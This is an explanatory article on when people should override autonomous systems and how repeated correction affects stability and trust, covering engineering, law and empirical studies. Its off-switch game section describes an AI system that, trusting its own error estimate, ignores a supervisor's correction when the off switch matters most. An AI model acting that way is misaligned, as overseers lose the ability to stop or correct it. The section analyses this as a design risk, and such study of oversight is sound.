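# Human override of autonomous systems: when to intervene, and how repeated intervention affects stability and trust

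## What counts as an override

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include robotaxis, aircraft autopilots, trading software and AI agents that write code or do online research for a user. Their makers nearly always give people some way to stop them, correct them or take over, and doing any of these is a human override. Engineers and psychologists worked out much of the vocabulary for this subject before modern AI, in factories and cockpits, where they kept meeting people who intervened clumsily or too late, and people who trusted the machine too much or too little to judge when to intervene.

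An operator is the person who supervises an autonomous system and may step in. (European AI law uses the same word for companies that make or deploy a system.) An intervention is any act, by a person or by a rule people set in advance, that changes, pauses or stops what the system is doing. An override is an intervention in which a human decision replaces the system's own. For example, a user who enters a password that a stuck agent lacks intervenes by letting it continue, but does not override it, because the user has not replaced any of its decisions.

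*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an intervention is always temporary and the system resumes its task after a set time or a certain event. That excludes the emergency stop, which shuts the process down and forces a restart, and reconfiguration, which alters the system permanently. Herrmann gives the example of an office coffee machine. Turning a knob to add water to one cup is an intervention, but if the knob changed every later cup, turning it would be reconfiguration. The wider definition is more useful for deciding when to step in, because an operator facing a misbehaving system has to choose among all of these options. Herrmann's distinction helps in deciding when to alter the system. Rare interventions give no reason to do so, but frequent and similar ones do, so if almost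 everyone in the office adds water, someone should change the preset.

### The parts of an intervention point

An intervention point is a place in a system's operation where intervention is possible. It has four parts: a trigger (the condition that calls for or causes the intervention), an authority (who may act), an action, and a way for control to return. In another of Herrmann's examples, a car is parking itself when a group of preschoolers approaches, which is the trigger. The driver has the authority, and the action is to pause the manoeuvre. Control returns when the children have passed and the car resumes.

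Designers can get any of the four wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends that each trigger specify which signal the monitor reads and how often, what threshold counts as a problem, what response must follow, and by what deadline. The deadline matters because an alarm is useless after the last safe moment to act. On authority, the survey recommends recording who or what was in control, when that changed, and whether the recipient actually took over. Without this record, the human and the machine may each wait for the other to act.

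Interventions differ in when they happen and what they do to the system. Approval requires the system to wait for a person's permission before it acts. Correction or takeover happens while the system is working, when an operator adjusts what it is doing or temporarily does the job by hand. A halt suspends or ends the activity without replacing it. A change to the settings alters the data, thresholds or rules the system will use for its next decisions. Herrmann's examples cover all four types, both for machines under continuous control and for software that decides case by case.

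| Kind of intervention | Machines and physical processes | Case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | An engineer checks a warning about a failing pump before the repair order goes out | A buyer reviews an automatic stock order before it proceeds |
| Correction or takeover | A driver steers by hand until the car is past a construction site | A user enters data about an emergency into the warehouse system |
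| Halt | Self-parking pauses while children pass | One order waits until a storm is over |
| Change to settings | A household cuts back automatic watering for some days | A user enters a rule that takes certain goods off the priority list |

Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by the mental effort they demand, from a simple pause to changes that affect several linked processes at once. Herrmann based the ranking on a psychological theory of planning and did not test it on users. It is still plausible that pausing is easy, because the operator only has to decide when to resume, and that setting a new threshold is hard, because its effects may appear much later and elsewhere.

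Who or what starts the intervention also matters. An operator may notice something and act unprompted, or the system may request human input because it has met an obstacle or was designed to check first. A rule that people wrote in advance may also halt the system with nobody watching. Such rules exist mainly because people react slowly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns collisions, loss of balance and other fast physical hazards to automatic protection, and leaves ambiguous or high-consequence decisions to humans when there is enough time to think.

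### Hard cases

A driver who brakes while using cruise control and lane-keeping overrides the speed control, but not an autonomous driver. Systems of this type sit at Levels 1 and 2 of the standard 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, where the human is still driving, even with feet off the pedals (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). The vehicle begins to take over the driving only at Level 3. The driver may also brake for a reason unrelated to any error, such as stopping for lunch, so anyone who counts brake presses as system failures will greatly overcount them.

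Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move past a published limit. The halt is an intervention, since people wrote the rule and it stops the trading programs. Whether it is also an override is less obvious. One could argue that the exchange's officials simply made their decision early. But nobody examined a particular program's order and put a different decision in its place; the exchange closed the market to everyone, human traders included. It makes more sense to call this an automatic halt and to keep "override" for cases in which somebody judged what the system was about to do or was doing. (Traders also know where the limit lies, which raises problems of its own.)

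AI agents are harder to fit into these definitions, because the same agent can give its user very different powers to intervene. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by the user's role. A "collaborator" can edit the agent's plan and take over the work at any time. A "consultant" can pause the agent and ask for changes but cannot take over. The agent stops for an "approver" only when it is blocked or needs consent to a consequential step. An "observer" has only an emergency off-switch.

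Suppose an agent asks permission before it logs in to a website. This is an approval prompt, a request for a person's permission before the system takes one action. The request is not an override, and neither is a yes. A no is one: the agent had chosen to log in, and the user's decision replaced that choice. (Whether people go on reading such prompts when they see dozens a day is a separate problem.)

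Rejecting a plan is also an override. In the essay's running example, an agent writing a research report proposes to end with a search for quantitative data, but drops the step because the user, as consultant, wants to see the research questions first. This is a mild override, because the agent had settled on an order of work and the user imposed another. When choosing the report's format, an agent built for an approver picks bullet points and asks for confirmation, whereas one built for a consultant may ask what the user would like. A user who prefers full paragraphs would reject the first agent's choice but only answer the second agent's question, so a log would record an override only for the first, even though the preference is the same. Override counts therefore depend partly on how the designers phrased the question, and comparisons of these counts between products deserve suspicion.

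### Stopping safely, and staying stopped

A system's fallback state is what it does while it is stopped or waiting for a human. For a program that reorders stock, doing nothing is usually fine. For a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous, an immediate stop can itself cause injury, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists gentler alternatives such as a controlled retreat, setting the load down safely or handing over to a human. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial plants decades earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She recommends automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and cheap, but someone or something has to stabilise an aircraft in flight. If a process can fail within seconds, no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building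 it.

An override latches if it stays in force until someone deliberately ends it. Herrmann describes truck drivers whose emergency braking assistant reacts to cars that cut in from a slip road. The unwanted braking annoys them, so some switch the assistant off before such junctions. Because the off-switch latches, the assistant stays off when they occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it has done so. Latching is better in some cases, such as after a serious fault, when a robot should wait for an inspection rather than restart itself on a timer.

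The EU's AI Act makes some of this mandatory for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the current text, providers must supply such a system in a form that lets its assigned overseers decide not to use it in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The overseers must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to names at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

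Of the four parts of an intervention point, the article covers authority and action well. It also covers the fallback state, but it has no rule on how control returns. On triggers, it requires only that overseers can monitor the system and detect anomalies. A recital to the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, goes a little further and calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

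None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, when the briefing was updated in October 2026.

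### Trust, reliance and skill

A right to override is of little use if the operator misjudges the system. Most later research uses the distinctions between trust, reliance and calibration in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help achieve the operator's goals even though the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is a behaviour, the observable choice to let the system act. The two often go together, but an operator may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. If a system is right 99 times in 100, an operator who treats it as right half the time is badly calibrated, and so is one who treats it as infallible.

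Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off. They distinguish two errors, misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (neglecting automation that would have helped). As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

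False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley attribute many of them to designers ignoring how rare the fault was. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm always catches it but also goes off in 1% of checks where there is no fault. Then 1,000 checks produce one true alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm is responding sensibly to its record, but will miss the fault when it occurs.

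Overrides are also a poor gauge of trust because people override for reasons that have little to do with it. Herrmann imagines a plant operator who has a spare pump ready and ignores a warning about the one in use to find out how good the warnings are. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present. She connects the habit with the value operators place on their skill, because they want to know that they could take over if they had to.

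Manual skill fades without practice, and Bainbridge notes that the sense of how large a correction to make, and when, suffers most. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in one direction and then the other. After months of watching a machine do the work, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, who cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the last correction. Operators of manual plants would also arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone called in by an alarm has to act on very little information. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so it requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human,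 may need the greatest investment in operator training.

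## When stepping in is worth its cost

An operator who is out of practice at running a process is less likely to save it in an emergency and more likely to disrupt it when nothing is wrong. Both problems reduce the value of stepping in, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose an operator sees signs that a system may be about to fail. Let p be the chance that it fails if nobody acts, and L the loss from that failure. Stepping in always has a downside c, such as a late delivery. If the system was going to fail, stepping in prevents the failure with probability q. If the system would have coped, stepping in does additional harm h. For instance, a safety driver who grabs the wheel while a robotaxi is steering correctly around a cyclist may hit the cyclist.

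Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. The expected loss from stepping in adds up the cost of acting, the failures that the operator does not manage to prevent, and the harm from needless overrides:

c + p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)h

Stepping in is the better choice when this sum is smaller than pL. Taking p(1 − q)L from both sides gives pqL > c + (1 − p)h, so the loss the operator can expect to prevent has to exceed the expected price of trying. Gathering the terms in p gives the threshold:

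p > (h + c) / (qL + h)

With L = 100, q = 0.6, h = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 12/70, or about 0.17. The operator should therefore step in even when the system would probably have coped. Right at the threshold, about five in every six overrides will turn out to be needless, so a record full of needless overrides does not show that the operator has poor judgement. (What those overrides do to trust in the system is a separate matter.)

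Suppose the same warning signs appear in a storm. The operator has less time and worse information, so q falls to 0.3, and h, the harm from a needless override, doubles because everything is moving faster. The threshold rises to 22/50, or 0.44. An operator who sees a 30% chance of failure should step in on a calm day, because that cuts the expected loss from 30 to 21. In the storm, stepping in would raise the expected loss from 30 to 37. Halving q alone would raise the threshold to 0.30, and doubling h alone would raise it to about 0.28.

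Operators need to be surer of trouble in bad conditions than on a calm day, but that doesn't mean they should step in less often, because p usually rises too. If the storm raises the chance of failure from 10% to 40%, the operator should stay out in both cases, but if it raises the chance to 50%, the operator should act.

The threshold also depends on which interventions are available. For a pause in automatic stock ordering, h and c might both be 1 and q might be 0.9, so a 3% chance of the same failure is enough to justify acting. If a sudden stop can injure someone, h is large and the threshold is much higher. If c is larger than qL, the threshold is above 1 and the operator should never act, because acting loses more than it saves on average even when failure is certain.

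The rule is weak because the operator has to estimate all these numbers, including their own chance of success. Someone who believes q is 0.6 when it is really 0.3 will act at 0.17, although the correct threshold (with h still at 10) is 0.30. Experience may not correct the mistake, because operators can easily blame the situation when a rescue fails and take credit when the system would have worked without their help.

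### Errors that build up gradually

The rule above assumes the operator decides at a single moment. Often, though, a system drifts slowly off target, and the operator can wait before correcting it. For example, a grower might supervise an automatic greenhouse where the temperature wanders at random around its target, and the variance of its deviation grows by s² every hour. Being off target by x degrees costs wx² an hour, so an error twice as large costs four times as much. Each correction puts the temperature back on target and costs k, whatever the size of the error.

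A tiny error costs almost nothing and a correction always costs k, so the grower should leave small errors alone and act only when the temperature reaches some distance b from the target in either direction. The range in between is the zone of inaction. Economists study the same problem in firms that have to pay to change a price. Avinash Dixit (1991) and Nancy Stokey, in *The Economics of Inaction* (2009), analysed models of this kind.

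To find the best b, work out what each choice costs per hour. An error that starts at zero takes b²/s² hours on average to wander a distance b. The grower therefore makes s²/b² corrections an hour, at a cost of ks²/b². Between corrections the error is most often near zero, and its probability density falls in a straight line to nothing at b on either side. The average squared error for that triangular shape is b²/6, so the errors themselves cost wb²/6 an hour. The total is

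wb²/6 + ks²/b²

A wider zone means larger errors but fewer corrections. Setting the derivative to zero gives wb/3 = 2ks²/b³, and so

b = (6ks²/w)^(1/4)

If the temperature typically wanders 1 degree in an hour (s = 1), being 1 degree off costs $6 an hour (w = 6), and a correction costs $16 (k = 16), the best threshold is 2 degrees, and the grower steps in about once every four hours. Now suppose volatility, meaning how widely and quickly conditions change, doubles, so that s = 2.

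| Conditions and threshold | Act at | Average time between corrections | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, best threshold | 2.0 degrees | 4 hours | $8 |
| Twice as volatile, best threshold | 2.8 degrees | 2 hours | $16 |
| Twice as volatile, old threshold | 2.0 degrees | 1 hour | $20 |

When volatility s doubles, the best threshold b widens by 41%, because b grows with the square root of s. Corrections still double, and a grower who keeps the old threshold makes four times as many as before. In general, interventions grow in proportion to s at the best threshold and in proportion to s² at a fixed one.

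We should therefore expect a sensible operator to intervene more often during a turbulent spell. If volatility has doubled and interventions have quadrupled, probably nobody adjusted the threshold. This isn't always a serious mistake. In the example, the unadjusted threshold costs only 25% more than the best one, and a fixed limit is easier for everybody to know. But the extra cost grows quickly with volatility. If the temperature became ten times as volatile, the old threshold would cost $404 an hour against $80 for the best one, and the grower would be making 25 corrections an hour.

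The model overstates how well an operator can correct, since each correction is instant and takes the error exactly to zero. It also leaves out hard limits. If the plants die at 5 degrees from the target, the grower can't let the zone widen past 5 however volatile the weather gets, and should probably keep it well below that. Finally, the model assumes the grower knows s. A grower who sees the temperature jump twice in an hour has to decide whether the weather has changed or whether both jumps happened by chance under the same conditions as before.

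### When operators know more than the system

Both calculations depend on how well the operator judges the system. The usual argument for letting people override is that they can see things the system can't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on the risk scores that criminal courts use and explained why this argument is hard to settle. A judge can take account of remorse, for example, which a score leaves out and which may help to predict what a defendant will do next. But judges also get tired, and they notice the defendant's demeanour, which may predict very little, so their extra information comes with extra noise.

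*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured the net effect of overrides by bail judges in a large US city. After an arrest, the judge receives a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant until the case ends. Judges may override the recommendation for any reason, but by law they should consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. This gives an unusually clear standard for a good decision. Across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

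A judge who prefers to release more people will tend to see more misconduct even if their predictions are excellent, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the benchmark was the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so all judges see a similar mix of people, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers could therefore follow the trend across judges up to a release rate of 100% and estimate how the whole group below that score would have behaved.

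The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues also report in their 2025 journal article that only 10% beat it. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is rather uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The people the judges chose to release had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released.

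That 10% matters because luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges. If a judge's early cases put their misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's, their later cases put it about 0.7 points above on average. The researchers split the judges into a group likely to do worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. The less accurate group raised misconduct by 3.5 points, and the more accurate group lowered it by 1.5. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked much the same on the factors it uses, so a court that tracked only override rates could not tell the groups apart.

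The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacks. The less accurate judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to vivid events. After a hearing about another defendant's arrest for a homicide or serious violent crime while on release, their release rate dropped by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while that of the more accurate judges barely moved. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the more accurate group.

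Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that judges did not score poorly merely because they were pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violence, rather than preventing missed court dates. The more accurate judges also tended to show smaller racial disparities. However, the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the 10% reliably, so a court could not simply limit the right to override to those judges.

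Pressure does not seem to improve overrides either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing a competitive election. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct hardly changed, and they returned to their earlier behavior soon afterwards.

A company can test overrides more directly than a court can, because it can decide at random where they take effect. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, did this at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged products that stores should stop carrying, and its merchants could override it and keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The overrides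 reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products in the growth stage, whose sales were still rising. This is plausibly because the software has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know which car models need it.

The same retail setting has also produced the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that a spare parts chain made 4.92% more profit when merchants could adjust the sales forecasts going into its inventory program. In an appendix, Kesavan and colleagues derive a condition that applies to any system whose output is a number. Write m for the system's error and a for the operator's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

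var(m) + var(a) + 2cov(m, a)

The adjustment adds var(a) simply because people are inconsistent, so it makes the result more accurate only if cov(m, a) is below −½var(a). In other words, the operator has to push against the system's errors reliably enough to pay for the noise. If adjustments are typically half as large as the errors, their correlation with the errors has to be stronger than −0.25, and if they are just as large, stronger than −0.5. An operator can thus know something true and useful that the system doesn't, act on it, and still make things worse. (The condition ignores any steady bias in the system, which an operator might correct without knowing anything about the case at hand.)

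Bail hearings may be close to the worst case for human judgement. The judges in that city usually decide from the written report before the hearing starts. The hearing lasts less than five minutes and the judge seldom asks questions, so there is little chance to learn anything that isn't in the report.

College advisers at Georgia State University had far more information to work with. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme there in which an algorithm flagged students at risk of dropping out, while five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and chose what help to offer. The paper tested whether the advisers' choices were still related to students' later grades and persistence after accounting for everything an algorithm could have known. They were for five kinds of help, and the paper estimates that about two thirds of the advisers' actions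 plausibly drew on knowledge unavailable to an algorithm. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. This evidence is weaker than the judges' numbers because passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it, and because the advisers were mostly adding to what the algorithm did, not contradicting it.

Decisions at child-welfare hotlines come closer to a true override. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The paper also describes a worse outcome in Kentucky, where judges overrode the state's new default bail recommendations in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants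 than for comparable white ones.

Lee and colleagues showed college admissions officers a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random for each of 19,545 applications. The two models assigned different score bands to more than 70% of applicants, yet which score the officers saw made little difference to admission. This suggests that the officers didn't just copy the model. It doesn't show that they can tell a good score from a bad one, and admissions has no agreed right answer to check them against.

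Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions is still limited. The studies so far suggest that overrides are more likely to improve decisions when the operator has talked to the person or handled the product, and when the system has little relevant data. The operator's seniority and confidence are poor substitutes for these conditions. An operator who wants to override should be able to name a fact that the system lacks and say why it matters in this case.

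### What the right to override is worth

If most judges would do better by following the algorithm, should they have the right to override it? *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a small model of this choice. The model describes when a robot would have reason to leave its own off switch alone, but the arithmetic also works for a designer deciding whether a system should wait for human approval.

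In the game, a robot can take an action that may help or harm a person. Its goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure whether the action is good. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is always at least as good as the other options, because the person allows only good actions.

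Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and blocking it is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a person who is always right is worth 6, so the right to override adds 4. If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 4 and the right to override adds only 2. At an error rate of 40% it adds nothing, and above that it lowers the average value.

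When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the right to override has positive value only if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot, so a better robot needs a better supervisor. If the robot's action is good 90% of the time, a person who errs in one case out of five makes things worse on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in their more general model, where the robot has less reason to defer as the person becomes less rational or the robot becomes more certain.

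Higher stakes can reverse this. If the robot is still right 90% of the time but a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, acting at once is worth −1, so without a supervisor the robot should switch itself off. Waiting for the same person, who still errs in one case out of five, is worth 5.2. A mediocre supervisor is worth having when mistakes are rare but very harmful, but makes results worse when mistakes do little harm.

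Letting a system decide for itself when to defer is risky, because it compares the person's error rate with its own estimate of how often it is wrong. If that estimate is much too low, the system will ignore a supervisor who was right to intervene, and it will do so in just the situations where the off switch matters most. The off-switch game therefore gives designers a decent reason to drop approval for routine actions with a long record, but a much weaker reason to let the system decide when it no longer needs an off switch.

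### Rationing overrides

A designer can also allow overrides but limit how often people use them. Limits often exist anyway, because a supervisor's hours or a hospital's beds are limited. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a person should use a fixed number of overrides over a fixed number of decisions. At each decision, the person sees how much an override would gain and either uses one or saves it. The best plan is to override when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving that override for later. This value is higher when more decisions remain and lower when more overrides are left.

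How patient the person should be depends on how the gains vary. Suppose the person can override the system only once in two periods. In one workplace, an override gains nothing half the time and 10 the other half. In another, it gains nothing half the time, 2 in 45% of periods, and 82 in the remaining 5%. The average gain is 5 in both, so an override saved for the second period is worth 5. The person should therefore use it in the first period only for a gain of at least 5. That happens half the time in the first workplace but only once in 20 periods in the second, where the person should usually wait, even when an override would gain 2.

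Pokharel and colleagues prove that the size of the gains doesn't affect how often one should override. If every gain in the example were ten times as large, the saved override would also be worth ten times as much, so the person would make the same choices. How unequal the gains are does matter, because people should save their overrides when a rare one can prevent a disaster but can use them early when the gains are all similar.

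The expected-loss rule can include a budget for interventions. If saving an intervention for later is worth v, then using it now adds v to c, and the threshold becomes (h + c + v)/(qL + h). In the calm-weather example, v = 15 raises the threshold from 0.17 to about 0.39. An operator who watches many systems should therefore tolerate more risk in each than an operator who watches only one.

It is less clear whether people ration their overrides like this. Pokharel and colleagues studied records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, where caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and more stable. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement and counted departures from it as overrides. When more transitional places had opened up in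 the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter if the tree had predicted transitional housing. The odds fell by 19% for each typical increase in the number of openings. This fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that caseworkers place more households in transitional housing when more of it is available.

Departures were also more common on Mondays and in October, when the federal budget year begins. People may have used their overrides early, or a weekend backlog could have left harder cases for Monday. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

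The spare-parts merchants' results hint at what a limit on overrides might achieve. According to Kesavan and colleagues, 97% of the net gain from the merchants' adjustments came from the fifth of products with the highest margins, and in some lower-margin groups the adjustments lost money. Yet among established products, the merchants adjusted 82% of the high-margin ones and 79% of the low-margin ones. If they had been allowed far fewer adjustments and had used them on the most profitable products, the chain would have kept nearly all of the benefit. The same limit would help the bail judges less, because most of them could not tell which of their overrides were good.

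## How large or late corrections make a system less stable

Most operators can't put a system exactly on target with every correction, as the grower in the greenhouse example could, because the readings they react to are noisy and often out of date. An operator who responds to every reading can leave the system further from its target than if nobody had touched it.

### Correcting for chance

The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel and a marble, an idea he credited to the statistician Lloyd Nelson. Someone fixes the funnel above a target on a sheet of paper, drops the marble through it and marks where the marble stops. The marble rolls a little differently each time, so it usually misses even when the funnel points at the target.

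In *Tampering Dynamics*, Georgantzas and Orsini describe the four rules that Deming compared for aiming the next drop. Rule 1 is to leave the funnel alone. Under Rule 2, the person moves the funnel from its current position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction. Under Rule 3, the person measures the move from the target instead, so after a miss of 3 inches to the left, the funnel goes 3 inches to the right of the target. Under Rule 4, the person puts the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped.

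Reshef's *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces Deming's results for 15 drops along a single line. Every rule used the same random rolls, so only the aiming differed.

| Rule | Typical miss (root mean square) | Largest miss | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leave the funnel alone | 2.8 | 5 | Misses stay about the same size |
| 2. Correct from the last position | 4.5 | 10 | Variance is twice that of Rule 1 |
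| 3. Correct from the target | 9.2 | 16 | Swings from side to side keep growing |
| 4. Follow the last marble | 4.2 | 7 | Results wander ever further away |

A careful operator might well choose Rule 2. On the fifth drop under this rule, the marble stopped 3 units right of the target, so the funnel moved 3 units left, to 5 units left of the target. The next marble happened to roll 5 units left of the funnel and missed by 10. If the funnel had stayed over the target, the same roll would have missed by 5.

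A more cautious operator could correct only part of each miss. The gain, g, is the share of an observed error that a correction tries to remove at once, so Rule 2 has a gain of 1. Write m for the distance between the funnel and the target, and e for the marble's random roll, which has variance σ². The marble misses by m + e, and the operator then moves the funnel to

m′ = m − g(m + e) = (1 − g)m − ge

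Once the process has settled down, m and m′ have the same variance, V. Each roll is independent of where the funnel was, so V = (1 − g)²V + g²σ², which gives V = gσ²/(2 − g). Adding the variance of the next roll gives the variance of the misses:

2σ²/(2 − g)

Full correction, a gain of 1, doubles the variance. A gain of 0.5 adds 33% and a gain of 0.2 adds 11%. At a gain of 1.5 the variance is four times the original, and at 2 or more it grows without limit. Any gain above zero increases the variance here, because the last miss contains no information about the next one.

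Deming called such corrections tampering. He drew on Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who sketched the first modern control chart in 1924. Shewhart separated chance causes of variation, which are part of how a process normally works, from assignable causes, such as a machine that has started to produce defects. According to Georgantzas and Orsini, chance causes account for 80 to 90% of the variation in products and services. An operator can't remove that variation by adjusting the settings, because removing it requires redesigning the process.

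A control chart plots each measurement between two control limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. If the variation follows a bell curve, a stable process crosses a limit only about once in 370 readings, so a crossing is decent evidence that something has changed. Three standard deviations of the Rule 1 results are about 8.5 units. None of those drops missed by that much, but the miss of 10 under Rule 2 would have crossed the limit. An operator's needless corrections can produce a result that looks like a real fault and seems to need another correction.

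Reshef stresses that control limits have to come from measurements of the process, not from what a customer or manager requires. Suppose a machine's output varies with a standard deviation of 2 and the customer will accept errors of up to 3. About 13% of the output will be unacceptable even when the machine is working normally. An operator who adjusts the machine after each unacceptable item will increase that percentage.

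### Why a drifting process needs correction

Deming's result depends on the funnel staying where the operator put it. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that such stability is uncommon in continuous-process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. Kacker and Zhang (2008), in *On-Line Process Control*, describe drift as the usual natural state of manufacturing processes.

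If something nudges the funnel between drops, its position carries over to the next drop, so the last miss does contain useful information. Suppose each nudge is random and has variance τ². The same method as before gives the variance of the misses as

2σ²/(2 − g) + τ²/(g(2 − g))

The first term is the harm from reacting to noise, and the second is the drift left uncorrected. In this table, the random rolls have a variance of 1.

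| Gain | No drift | Slow drift (τ² = 0.05) | Fast drift (τ² = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.50 |

The best gain is 0.2 for the slow drift and 0.5 for the fast one. The operator should correct a larger share of each error when the process itself varies more, but a smaller share when only the readings have become noisier. An operator who sees the readings fluctuate more than usual may not know which of these has happened.

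*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes a drifting process at a General Electric plant that made a polymer resin in batches. Material left over from one batch affected the next, so errors tended to persist. Skilled operators varied the amount of catalyst to keep the resin's viscosity near a target of 100. The researchers replaced the operators' judgement with a simple rule. It started from 80% of the last batch's catalyst adjustment, then subtracted 0.4 gallons for every unit by which that batch had exceeded the target. The researchers estimated that a gallon raised viscosity by 1.5 units, so the rule cancelled about 60% of the latest error.

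For 106 batches from 1988, the typical error would have been 6.00 units with a fixed amount of catalyst. The operators' interventions reduced it to 4.15, and the rule would have reduced it further, to an estimated 2.96. After the plant adopted the rule and a chart to monitor it, the standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35%, although other engineering work probably contributed.

The plant needed the chart because steady correction can hide a fault. If a valve starts to leak, the rule compensates for much of the effect, so the product looks nearly normal. The chart added up small errors in the same direction until the total was too large to be chance. The staff used it to find a faulty catalyst valve and reactions that could not shed or absorb heat fast enough.

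### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose an operator supervises an automatic water heater whose thermometer reading lags by two minutes. The tank suddenly becomes 10 degrees too hot. Once a minute, the operator adjusts the heater to remove 80% of the displayed error. If the thermometer had no delay, the error would fall to 2 degrees after one correction and 0.4 after two.

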